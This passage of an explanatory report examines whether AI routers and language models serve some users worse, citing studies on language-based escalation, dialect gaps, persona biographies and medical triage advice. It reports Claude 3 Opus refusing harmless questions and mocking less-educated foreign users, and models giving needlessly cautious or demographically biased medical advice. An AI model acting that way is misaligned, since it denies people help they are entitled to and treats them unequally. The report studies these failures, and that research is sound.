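The larger model would help all four languages by about the same amount, yet the joint ranking uses it noticeably less for English. Compared with equal quotas, this lowers English accuracy by 1.35 points and raises accuracy in each of the other languages by between a quarter and just over half a point.

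### Why English gets less

The small models are usually better at English and therefore more confident in their English answers. Qwen3's small model got 72% of the English reading questions right, compared with 39% to 43% in the other languages. Its English answers tend to have larger margins, so they are the last to be escalated.

In that case, it mostly made sense for the router to use Qwen3's larger model less for English, where it added 16 points, than for the other languages, where it added 27 to 30. Equal quotas reduced overall accuracy by 0.69 points.

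The same reading test gave a different result with Llama 3.2. The small model also scored higher in English than in the other languages, but the larger model raised the English score by 36 points and the others by only 23 or 24. The router escalated 42% of the English questions and 68% of the Bangla ones. It escalated English questions least often, even though they had the most to gain from the larger model.

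Under the ideal rule, the benefit of escalating depends on *q* − *r*, the small model's chance of error minus the larger model's. The mistake arises because a confidence margin is at best a guide to *q*. If the larger model is much better at English than at Bangla, *r* is much lower for English, but the small model's confidence can't show that.

On the academic test, the margin wasn't even a good guide to *q*. Of the fifth of answers the small models were most confident in, between 63% and 86% were wrong. Escalating by confidence on this test did about as well as escalating at random, except with Llama, where it did about one point better.

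Confidence can also be a better guide to escalation in one language than another. When Qwen3's confidence was used to rank questions on the reading test, a question the larger model would correct ranked ahead of one it wouldn't 79% of the time in English and 62% to 65% of the time in the other languages. A Bangla speaker might therefore get more escalations but have more of them go to questions the larger model wouldn't correct, as with the group with the noisy score in the earlier example.

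English speakers remain far better off overall. Under the joint ranking, English accuracy is 9 points above Hindi and 13 above Urdu. Equal quotas close the allocation gap against English but slightly widen its accuracy lead, which grows from 13.2 points to 14.9 over Urdu. Equal quotas had little effect on total accuracy. In seven of the nine combinations, the difference from the joint ranking was too small to distinguish from chance, and each method was slightly better in one of the other two.

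A company would probably not escalate half of its requests, because each escalated request uses both models. At that rate, the cascade took between 1% and 32% less time than sending everything to the larger model. Hossen and colleagues report much bigger savings when only a quarter of questions escalate, but they give the language shares only for the case where half do.

The same question can also be much harder for a model in one language than in another. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, a 2026 paper on predicting whether a model will succeed, reports that Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of a set of mathematics problems in English, 53.7% in Arabic and 14.5% in Swahili. A router that judged only the mathematics would send English and Swahili speakers to the same small model, which would succeed about a fifth as often in Swahili as in English.

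### Routers that people actually use

Koul simulated routers, as did Hossen and colleagues, so neither study shows what any company's product does. Their questions have short, checkable answers, but the tenant needs several paragraphs of advice and perhaps a few follow-up questions. Apart from Claude Opus, their models had at most 8 billion parameters. Being sent to a weaker model may do less harm when that model is good, as with OpenAI's Luna and Sol, whose factual error rates were fairly close.

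No published audit seems to have sent a deployed router the same request from different kinds of users and compared which model tier each user got. The closest test by language is *PolyRoute* (2026), which checked a released router that detects a message's language and chooses between an English model and a multilingual one. The router sent 313 of the 322 non-English messages to the multilingual model. The other nine, all in Turkish, went to the English model. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet, but *PolyRoute* didn't investigate the cause of these errors. Overall accuracy was 77.3%, the same as when the multilingual model handled everything. The result is reassuring, but choosing a model for a language is easier than judging how much effort a request needs.

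Amazon's routers choose between a stronger and a weaker model, which is closer to the tenant's situation. AWS, the company's cloud business, warns customers that its prompt routing is "only optimized for English prompts". This doesn't show that people writing in other languages get the weaker model, because a router that handles a language badly could instead send too many prompts to the stronger one.

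Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested two of Amazon's routers by type of task. The router that chose between Llama models sent 75% of writing tasks to the stronger model, but only 24% of easy programming problems. For the router that chose between Anthropic models, the figures were 70% and 7%. A version of the open-source RouteLLM did nearly the reverse, sending 20% of writing tasks and almost all of the easy programming problems to the stronger model. Someone who mostly wants help with letters to a landlord would therefore get the stronger model much more often with Amazon's routers. But the study compared tasks, not users, and the routers chose between different pairs of models.

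Wording alone can change which model a commercial router chooses. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to heavily rewrite a sample of 420 queries by paraphrasing them, polishing their grammar, swapping in synonyms or adding typos. Microsoft's Azure router chose the same model for the original and rewritten queries only 54% of the time, and Not Diamond's router did so 56% of the time.

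Some of those changes may have been harmless. Not Diamond's router had 26 models to choose from in this test, and a switch between two equally good ones counted as a change. The rewriting was also extreme, with instructions for typos that asked for barely decipherable text. More importantly, Lu and colleagues report how often the model changed but not whether the new model was stronger or weaker. Breaking the results down by direction and kind of rewriting would show whether bad spelling tends to lead to a weaker model and polished grammar to a stronger one.

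ChatGPT would be the obvious product to audit, but hundreds of millions of its users no longer have a router to test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. ChatGPT Business still has automatic thinking. OpenAI explains on its help page that a setting called "Higher intelligence" controls whether ChatGPT can add thinking while Instant is selected. An auditor with a Business account could turn this setting on and send both of the tenant's messages many times, but would need some way to tell when the extra thinking had happened.

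## Does the same model answer some users worse?

A fair router can't make answers equally good if the model behind it answers some people worse than others. In Koul's test, which used no router, Claude Opus got fewer questions right when they were asked in dialect than in standard English.

Researchers look for such gaps by keeping the model, its settings and the question the same and changing only a cue about the user. The cue can be separate from the question, such as a short biography before it, or it can be the wording itself, as in the tenant's two messages. Comparing the two kinds of test helps to find the cause. A model might misread a question in halting English, but misreading wouldn't explain a worse answer to a plainly worded science question that follows a biography.

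### Biographies before exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. One biography describes Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD. Another describes Alexei, who lives in a small Russian village, had little schooling, and likes fishing and mending old cars. He describes himself in broken English.

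The cleanest comparison uses four biographies that pair two countries with two levels of education. Within each country, the hobbies are identical and the language is very similar. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and test | No biography | US, more education | Iran, more education | US, less education | Iran, less education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
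| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude did much worse when the user was both less educated and Iranian. On the science questions, it scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated American, and 0.7 points higher for the educated Iranian. If those effects added up, Claude would have answered 92.4% of the questions correctly for the less educated Iranian. Its actual score was 23 points lower.

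The results are less uniform than MIT News' *Study*, the university's account of the research, suggests when it reports significant drops for less educated users and non-native speakers across all three models and both sets of questions. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the table above, though its science score fell by two or three points with another set of less educated biographies. Llama 3 scored 12 to 23 points lower on science with every biography than with none, and the educated American's drop was nearly the largest. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 scored higher with every biography than with none. Any text in front of a science question may distract a small model, so it is fairer to compare the biographies with each other.

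A foreign biography could also raise accuracy. When the researchers adapted biographies of real doctoral students, Claude got 82% of the TruthfulQA questions right for a Chinese man, compared with 78% when given no biography and 76% for an Iranian man. The biographies differed in more than the country, so some of the gap may come from their wording.

### Refusals and mockery

Part of Claude's loss came from refusing to answer. It refused 10.9% of questions from foreigners with little education, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography and between 3% and 4% of questions from educated foreigners and from Americans at either level of education. GPT-4 refused fewer than 0.2% of questions from every group, and Llama fewer than 2%.

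In some of the refusals, Claude withheld harmless facts that it gave to everybody else. It wouldn't tell one villager which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, partly because the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music. In another refusal, it explained that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of those Claude gave to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. In some replies, Claude seemed to be impersonating the user instead of helping. When asked how to beat inflation, it said it was speaking in broken English and then wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters."

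The researchers acknowledge that the test is unusual. Few people describe their lives before asking about the water cycle, and language models wrote many of the biographies, which lean on stereotypes. But assistants with a memory feature store facts about users and consult them later, so a milder version of this situation could occur without anyone typing a biography.

All three models also date from 2024 or earlier, although MIT News reports that the researchers presented the work at the AAAI conference in January 2026. No one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. Outright refusals may be much rarer now. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended medical questions across nine languages and that Gemini 3 Flash refused none. But that test compared languages, not kinds of user, and a model that never refuses can still give some people worse answers.

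*PersonaCUABench* (2026), the most recent study to compare kinds of user, tested nine models as agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Average task completion was 0.69 for the original requests, 0.50 for requests from expert users and 0.40 for those from senior users. Every model did worse for every group than with the original requests. However, the requests were rewritten for each group and may have left out details from the originals. The rewriting probably explains a good part of the drop, since completion was much lower even for the experts' requests.

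### The same problem in another dialect

A better test of wording needs rewritten questions that keep their original meaning. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, keeping every number and condition. Other speakers of the dialect checked that the rewritten problems sounded natural, and people who don't speak it checked that they kept the essential information. The collection is called ReDial.

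Here are the percentages that some of the models solved. The last column gives the gap when the prompt also told the model to reason step by step:

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap | Gap with step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
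| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Across all 13 models, the average fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Only Llama 3 8B had no significant drop. The one model trained to reason at length, o1-preview, had the smallest gap of the stronger models. Later reasoning models may also have smaller gaps, but one model is weak evidence for that, and the tests ended in December 2024.

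GPT-4o's large gap comes mostly from the 240 planning problems. These list the steps of a job, such as preparing for a first fishing trip, and ask for the shortest possible time when some steps can happen at once. GPT-4o solved 78% of them in standard English and 31% in African American English. That is about 113 fewer correct answers, out of 141 fewer on the whole collection.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues had models restate each problem in standard English before solving it, which generally raised scores in both varieties. But models still did worse on African American English problems after restating them than on standard English problems without restating them. Restating also made the answers longer, so serving speakers of the dialect would cost more, and they would still get worse results.

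### Does a programmer's background change the code?

The answer to a programming problem should depend little on who is asking. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 1,055 programming problems. Each prompt described the developer the model was assisting, except for a neutral prompt with no description. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders, and junior or senior experience.

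The models clearly noticed the descriptions. About two-thirds of Gemini's answers contained a culturally specific greeting, such as "Hola" or "Namaste".

The descriptions had little effect on whether Gemini's programs worked. Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and between 64.0% and 67.4% with the descriptions. Only the difference for a junior, non-binary Indian developer remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini solved 78 problems with the neutral prompt that it failed for this developer, and solved 40 for this developer that it failed with the neutral prompt.

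Gupta and colleagues ran each condition only once, so a single lucky run of the neutral prompt could explain why all 18 descriptions scored below it. Comparing the descriptions with each other avoids this problem. On average, Gemini solved 65.4% of problems for the junior developers and 66.5% for the senior ones.

There was a bigger difference in how easy the programs would be to maintain, as scored by a standard formula that penalises long and complicated code. The researchers measured it with Cliff's delta:

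*δ* = (chance that the described user's program scores higher) − (chance that it scores lower)

where each chance refers to a random program from each condition. The average *δ* was −0.42 for junior developers and −0.19 for senior ones. The largest gap, for a junior Spanish woman, was −0.52, which means that the neutral prompt's program had the better score in roughly three pairings out of four.

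Gupta and colleagues suggest that Gemini wrote wordier, more explanatory code for juniors. This isn't necessarily worse service, because a beginner might welcome such code. GPT-OSS showed no significant differences in maintainability.

GPT-OSS seemed to produce better programs when it had a description, solving 41.2% of problems on average compared with 36.7% for the neutral prompt. Much of this gain may be an artefact of missing answers. The model gave no answer to 275 problems with the neutral prompt and about 203 with each description, mostly because its reasoning ran past the length limit. The reported percentages match whole numbers of correct programs out of all 1,055 problems, so the missing answers seem to have counted as failures. Among the answers it did give, about 49.6% were correct with the neutral prompt and 51.0% with a description, a gap of only 1.4 points.

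### One identity, several cues

These studies signal who the user is in different ways, and the choice of signal can change the result. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of signalling the same age, gender or race to seven models. Four used a name or an explicit statement, in either the user's message or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first). The other two used past conversations, written either by people or by language models.

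The tasks included medical and legal advice, salary suggestions, judging health claims, and deciding who was at fault in disputes people had posted on Reddit. With eight tasks and three kinds of trait, each cue was tested on 24 combinations. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in one of them. An explicit statement in the user's message, such as "I am" followed by a gender, produced one in 20. Past conversations with real people, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue, produced one in nine of the 24, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

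The direction of the gap sometimes also changed with the cue. In the Reddit disputes, verdicts tended to be more accurate for Black users than for white users when the cue was past conversations, but less accurate when it was an explicit statement of race. A researcher who tested only one cue could have concluded that either group got worse answers, depending on the cue.

The realistic cue has its own weakness, because Weeber and colleagues didn't control what the past conversations were about. If one group's conversations were more political, for example, a model could be responding to the politics.

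In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Weeber and colleagues compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels. They report that dialect and explicit labels had the strongest effects. A biography in the user's message is close to an explicit label, so the 23-point loss for the less educated Iranian may be a poor guide to what happens when a model has to guess someone's background from a name. This objection applies less to ReDial, because the dialect is in the question and a speaker who writes that way can't leave it out.

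### Does the model misread the message?

Some errors on ReDial look like plain misunderstanding. The dialect version of one programming problem said "you gon' write a python function" and gave the function's name. GPT-4o took this as a general remark and missed the instruction about the name. A wrong function name alone can make a program fail an automatic test, even if a human programmer would simply rename the function.

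In at least one case, the rewritten problem may be at fault. In it, a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and on Sunday he sells "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o read this as 15 more than on Saturday, which Lin and colleagues count as an error. Many people would read it the same way, although that reading contradicts the first statement.

The researchers tested whether unfamiliar language explains the whole gap by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. For Llama 3.1 70B, average perplexity was 9.4 for the standard English problems and 17.5 for the African American English ones. They then added typos to the standard English until it was at least as hard to predict as the dialect. The typos lowered performance, but the larger models they tested still did worse on the dialect than on misspelled text with similar perplexity.

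They also used a program to insert features of African American English by rule, which lowered most models' scores much less than the human rewriting did. Koul's dialect questions and the jacket question to Amazon's Rufus also came from conversion programs, so such tests may understate the problem for real speakers.

None of this rules out misunderstanding, because two texts can be equally hard to predict without being equally easy to misinterpret. Nor does the fact that restating the problem didn't help, since a model that has misread a problem will restate its misreading. But misunderstanding can't easily explain Claude's results with the biographies. The question about ovulation was in the same standard English for every user, and Claude answered it correctly when given a different biography.

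### Does it imitate how people answer such users?

A model could learn condescension from human writing, as it could learn respect for status. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers judged non-native speakers to be less intelligent and less competent. They also suggest a possible cause in later training, when people rate a model's answers. Raters who don't know a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so the model could learn to tell less educated users what they seem to expect.

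Claude's mock dialect is a very direct sign of imitation, but the imitation took two forms. Sometimes Claude talked down to Alexei, and sometimes it answered as Alexei might have. The second form may have come more from the layout of the prompt, in which a first-person biography runs straight into a question, than from a low opinion of villagers. Other models didn't follow the pattern. Llama 3 did best on TruthfulQA with the less educated Iranian's biography, whereas imitating an uneducated person should have made it repeat more of the test's misconceptions.

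More recent models imitate users in a subtler way. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests, mostly for help with writing, into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. The answers mostly didn't repeat the spelling mistakes in a request, but they did reproduce its weak organisation and narrow vocabulary. If the same holds for the tenant's casual message, the letter to the landlord might be correctly spelled but poorly argued.

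The answers to less fluent requests were also worse overall. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, using a good translation of the request to judge what the user had wanted. Each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effect is the same at every level, going from the lowest to the highest rating on a single aspect of fluency would add 0.12 to 0.42 points, and the upper end would be about as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

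But one of those aspects was content, and the translator's instructions for the lowest level asked for vague or off-topic ideas. A vague request partly explains a vague answer. Spelling and punctuation also had one of the larger effects, though they change what a person is asking for much less. The model could still be misreading these requests rather than imitating them, because Zhou and colleagues suggest that both content and spelling affect how clear a request is.

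### Does it reason less?

A model that sets its own reasoning length could also create an allocation gap by stopping early when a message is haltingly written. This is the least tested of the three explanations, because studies of user groups have mostly recorded whether answers were right, not how much work went into them.

Matching effort to judged importance can't account for much of Claude 3's behaviour, because the models were prompted to give one of the answer choices and nothing else, which left little room to work through the question.

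ReDial offers a hint in its favour. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step cut the gap between its standard English and dialect scores on the planning problems from 47 points to 10. The standard English score barely changed (78% without the instruction and 76% with it), but the dialect score rose from 31% to 66%. One would expect this if GPT-4o was already working through the problems step by step in standard English but not in the dialect.

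Results from the other models don't support a general rule. When Lin and colleagues added the instruction, the gap shrank for five of the 12 models they tested both ways and grew for seven. The average gap fell only from 7.2 points to 7.0. If too little reasoning were the usual cause, asking for more should have narrowed the gap more often.

The missing GPT-OSS answers are another clue, since they were lost when very long reasoning ran past the limit. Describing the developer reduced the number of lost answers, which suggests that it shortened the longest reasoning. The developer's experience and nationality made little difference to that number. The model lost an average of 206 answers for each junior description and 200 for each senior one, and the averages for the three nationalities were between 198 and 210. This measure is crude, but it gives no sign that GPT-OSS reasoned less for developers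 of a particular nationality or experience level.

Irrelevant text before a question can shorten a model's reasoning considerably. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested recent models on difficult problems, presented either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. On one set of science questions, the extract reduced GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from an average of 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 58%. Gemini 3 Flash also reasoned less after the extract, but its accuracy stayed at 89.6%.

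The models mostly cut back on checking their answers. In one model that Rodionov and colleagues examined closely, reasoning was 12% shorter up to the first possible answer and 36% shorter after it. In another model, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened reasoning by 18%.

That experiment did not compare user groups, but it makes the others harder to interpret. A biography is also irrelevant text, so a model could reason less after reading one, whoever it describes. The same effect could produce a gap between real users if some include more background than others. A tenant who describes the boiler, the neighbours and last winter's argument before mentioning the notice might get an answer that the model has checked less carefully.

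*DRIFTLENS* (2026) looks more directly at how details an assistant has stored about a user shift its reasoning. It uses questions for which those details mostly shouldn't matter, and annotators agreed they were irrelevant in 87% of cases. But reasoning can shift without getting shorter. To tell whether a model gives some users less effort, researchers would need to record how long it reasons about the same question for each kind of user, then test whether the accuracy gap closes when it reasons for the same length of time for everyone.

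## Do AI systems misjudge how much medical care people need?

When someone asks an assistant whether a rash can wait until Monday, its advice to stay at home or go to hospital shows how serious it estimates the problem to be. Researchers usually have to infer how important a router or model rated a request, but here they can read the estimate in the reply and compare it with what doctors would advise.

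### Rewriting the patient's message

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote about 200 patient messages in nine ways each, all meant to keep the medical facts the same. Some messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, and the rest were from invented cancer patients. The researchers excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where changing the patient's gender would change the medical facts.

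Two of the rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. Two changed the tone, so that "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash" (uncertain) or "Oh god, I've developed a rash" (colourful). The other five added typos or stray spaces, replaced full stops with exclamation marks, or put everything in capitals or lower case. The typos and stray spaces represented the writing of people with limited English or little practice with computers.

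Four models, including GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, answered each message in their own words. Another model then read each answer and extracted a yes or no to three questions:

- MANAGE: should the patient look after the problem at home?
- VISIT: should the patient see a clinician in person?
- RESOURCE: does the patient need a test, a scan, a referral or something similar?

Models can change their advice even when the message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the changes they got by simply running the original message again. These are the results for the self-care question, in percentage points:

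| Rewrite | Any change in advice | Change towards self-care | Wrong change towards self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average reported for all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The last column can be higher than the one before it because it uses only the messages for which the researchers had doctors' answers.

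On average, about three-fifths of the extra changes were towards staying at home. Typos changed the advice about as often as the other rewrites did, but their shift towards self-care was small enough to be due to chance. Lower case changed the advice a little less often, and nearly always towards self-care. The tenant's casual message is all in lower case, and one would hardly expect the lower case to matter more than the missing words.

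The rewrites didn't lower the models' overall accuracy on these questions. If the rewrites caused errors by sending people home, they must also have corrected about as many, perhaps by removing needless appointments. One of the study's three main measures counts changes in either direction. The other two count only reductions in care, which the researchers thought could do more harm than unnecessary care. They write that they wanted to show that the advice changes, not that it reliably changes in one direction.

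In a separate test, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 exam-style cases, and accuracy fell by about 7 points after the cases were rewritten. The average drop was nearly the same when the model questioned a simulated patient over several turns (7.6 points) as when it read the case (7.5 points), which hardly supports the claim in *The Medium is the Message* that the problem is worse in conversation.

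After most of the rewrites, the models were more likely to stop recommending a visit for women than for men, including when a visit was necessary. Self-care advice often changed more for men, but women were more likely to be wrongly told to stay at home. When the message contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

The pattern persisted after the researchers removed the gender markers from patients' messages. They asked each model to guess the gender of these patients and found similar gaps between those it guessed were women and those it guessed were men. But the women and men in this study also wrote about different complaints. If more of the women's cases were borderline, any disturbance would change the advice they received more often.

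### Would doctors change their advice too?

Rewriting a case can accidentally change its medical meaning, so it helps to know how doctors respond to the rewrite. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) was designed to compare how clinicians and models respond to rewritten cases. In September 2026, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity*, in which ten doctors between them read 671 cases in several versions. Three doctors answered the same three questions about each version, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer for the original wording counted as correct.

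The new tone changes were milder, adding at most a word or two per sentence, such as "really" or "maybe", but they could still shift the models' answers in either direction.

One patient had stomach pain with both diarrhoea and constipation, and suspected a spicy lunch. Neither the doctors nor any of the five models recommended tests. In the uncertain version, the patient "might have" both symptoms and the lunch "could be contributing". The doctors' advice stayed the same, but all five models recommended a test or another medical resource.

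Another patient, who was being treated for cancer, had a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. The doctors advised a visit and tests or a referral. The uncertain version said "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. The doctors again kept their advice, but four of the five models dropped both the visit and the tests.

The paper's accuracy figures allow a rough count of both kinds of error. Let *s* be the share of patients needing a visit whom a model sends to one, and *p* the share of the others whom it correctly doesn't send. Always giving the commoner answer would have been right about 85% of the time, and the commoner answer was presumably that the patient needed a visit. In that case

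accuracy = 0.85 × *s* + 0.15 × *p*

balanced accuracy = (*s* + *p*) ÷ 2

Llama 3.3 had an accuracy of 89.5% and a balanced accuracy of 68.6%, which gives *s* ≈ 98% and *p* ≈ 39%. It recommended a visit to almost everybody. The same calculation for the others gives these errors per 1,000 patients, to the nearest five:

| | Needed visits missed, original | Needed visits missed, gender swapped | Needless visits, original | Needless visits, gender swapped |
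|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 45 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55 | 165 | 20 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 140 | 325 | 35 | 80 |
| MedGemma 27B | 245 | 245 | 50 | 55 |

*Sense and Sensitivity* concludes that models recommend unnecessary care more often than doctors do, and four of the five models tested did so. But three of the five also missed more necessary visits than doctors did. Swapping the patient's gender mostly increased both kinds of error.

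The later study therefore confirms that irrelevant wording changes medical advice, but not that it mainly shifts that advice towards self-care. The earlier study tested for reductions in care and found them. It also used older models and let them answer freely, whereas the later one asked for a yes or no. Either difference could affect whether the advice shifts towards more or less care.

Some of the drops are suspiciously large. DeepSeek's accuracy on the visit question fell from 83% to about 60% after every rewrite, whether it changed "he" to "she" or added "maybe". A common cause seems more likely than separate reactions to gender and tone. GPT-4o produced all the rewrites, and the study had no control in which it reworded a case without changing gender or tone, so the rewriting itself could have lowered accuracy.

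A fairer comparison for tone uses only the Reddit messages, since the exam cases had no tone rewrites. On average across the three questions, colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 80% and the doctors' from 88% to 83%. Llama's accuracy fell about as much as the doctors', from 86% to 81%.

The data on gender also give some reason to doubt that models simply treat women's complaints as less serious. MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate on the visit question for women than for men. After the swap presented the same women as men, it was still 5.5 points less accurate for them, so most of the gap must come from something other than the stated gender, such as the complaints themselves. GPT-4o and Llama showed no clear gap at first, but after the swap they were 3 and 5 points more accurate for the patients presented as men. That fits a disadvantage for women, though the change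 from the original gap is small enough to be due to chance.

### Why too much care is also a failure

Telling everyone to see a doctor can do harm. A patient who goes needlessly can lose a day's pay, get a bill, and take up an appointment that someone else needs. A scan can find a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests. The financial burden is also unequal, since an uninsured patient pays more for the same unnecessary visit.

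"See a doctor" is also very easy to write. If an assistant gives almost everybody that answer, it hasn't told the person whether this problem needs a doctor, which is what they asked. The suggestion of "perhaps seeing a lawyer" in the thin answer the tenant got has the same weakness: it is hard to fault, but it leaves all the work to the tenant.

Still, some over-caution is worthwhile. Compared with the doctors in the table, Llama missed about 30 fewer necessary visits per 1,000 patients and recommended about 75 more needless ones. This is an improvement if missing a necessary visit is more than two and a half times as bad as recommending a needless one, which is surely true for chest pain but perhaps not for a mild rash. A system that is equally over-cautious about every complaint doesn't account for how serious each one could be, and a router with a fixed threshold has the same flaw.

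The yes-or-no questions don't capture some of these misjudgments. A "yes" to VISIT can mean a clinic appointment or the emergency department, so a model that sends someone with a heart attack to a clinic next week would be marked correct.

### How good is a majority of three doctors?

The doctors' majority view is a sensible standard, but it can be wrong about what a patient needed. The doctors read a short text and couldn't examine anyone or ask questions, and nobody knows how the patients fared. Most of the doctors were generalists, and the study didn't match them to cases by specialty.

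The doctors also disagreed with each other about whether patients could manage at home, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In 59 of 223 cases, the majority of the three doctors who read the colourful version answered that question differently from the original majority. Some of those doctors may have reacted to the tone, but since the panels varied, others may simply have had different opinions about the same patient.

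On the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three doctors 91.7% of the time, and individual doctors did so 90.5% of the time. This headline comparison is less informative than it looks because each doctor's own vote helped decide the majority, while GPT-4o had no vote. With three voters, the doctors' average agreement can't fall below two-thirds, however much they disagree.

The researchers also repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average and Qwen lost 13.0, while the doctors gained 0.8. The models' losses are good evidence that they respond to wording that didn't change the doctors' verdict. The small change in the doctors' score shows little, because the researchers had selected cases where the doctors' verdict was stable.

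A majority of doctors can also share a prejudice. Clinicians give some groups less attention, and the doctors here saw the patient's gender in the original text. If they underestimated women's pain, a model that made the same mistake would count as correct.

### The same emergency, a different patient

A paired audit can detect errors without relying on doctors' judgment. If the advice changes for a reason that has nothing to do with medicine, at least one version of the advice must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

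In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected 1.7 million recommendations. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), published by Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

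The models recommended more care for other groups, so they did not consistently recommend less for people with less standing. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. It says they recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* gives the same ratio, but relative to how often the assessment was medically warranted.

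Some of these differences are easier to defend than others. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer than a housed one, because a wound is hard to keep clean on the street and so their needs differ. It's much harder to see why a gay man with a sprained ankle should need a psychiatric assessment. Giving him one is more care in a sense, but it also insults him and may delay his treatment.

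The pattern held across all nine models, but it may be small. With 1.7 million recommendations, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, and Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions "occasionally". The test also stated each patient's background outright. Weeber and colleagues found that explicit labels tend to affect models more than names do, so the gaps may be smaller when a model has to guess a patient's background.

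*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, also found errors in both directions. Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients but judged that women needed less pain medication. Biases linked to education were less common than those linked to sex, ethnicity, income or insurance. By contrast, in the biographies given to Claude 3 Opus, low education combined with a foreign background lowered answer quality the most.

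### Questions that lean towards an answer

Patients also reveal what they hope or fear. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes what models tell patients about a treatment. They wrote pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", filled in real treatments and conditions, and gave the model the same clinical trial summaries with both questions. Another model then classified the direction of the evidence in each answer as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

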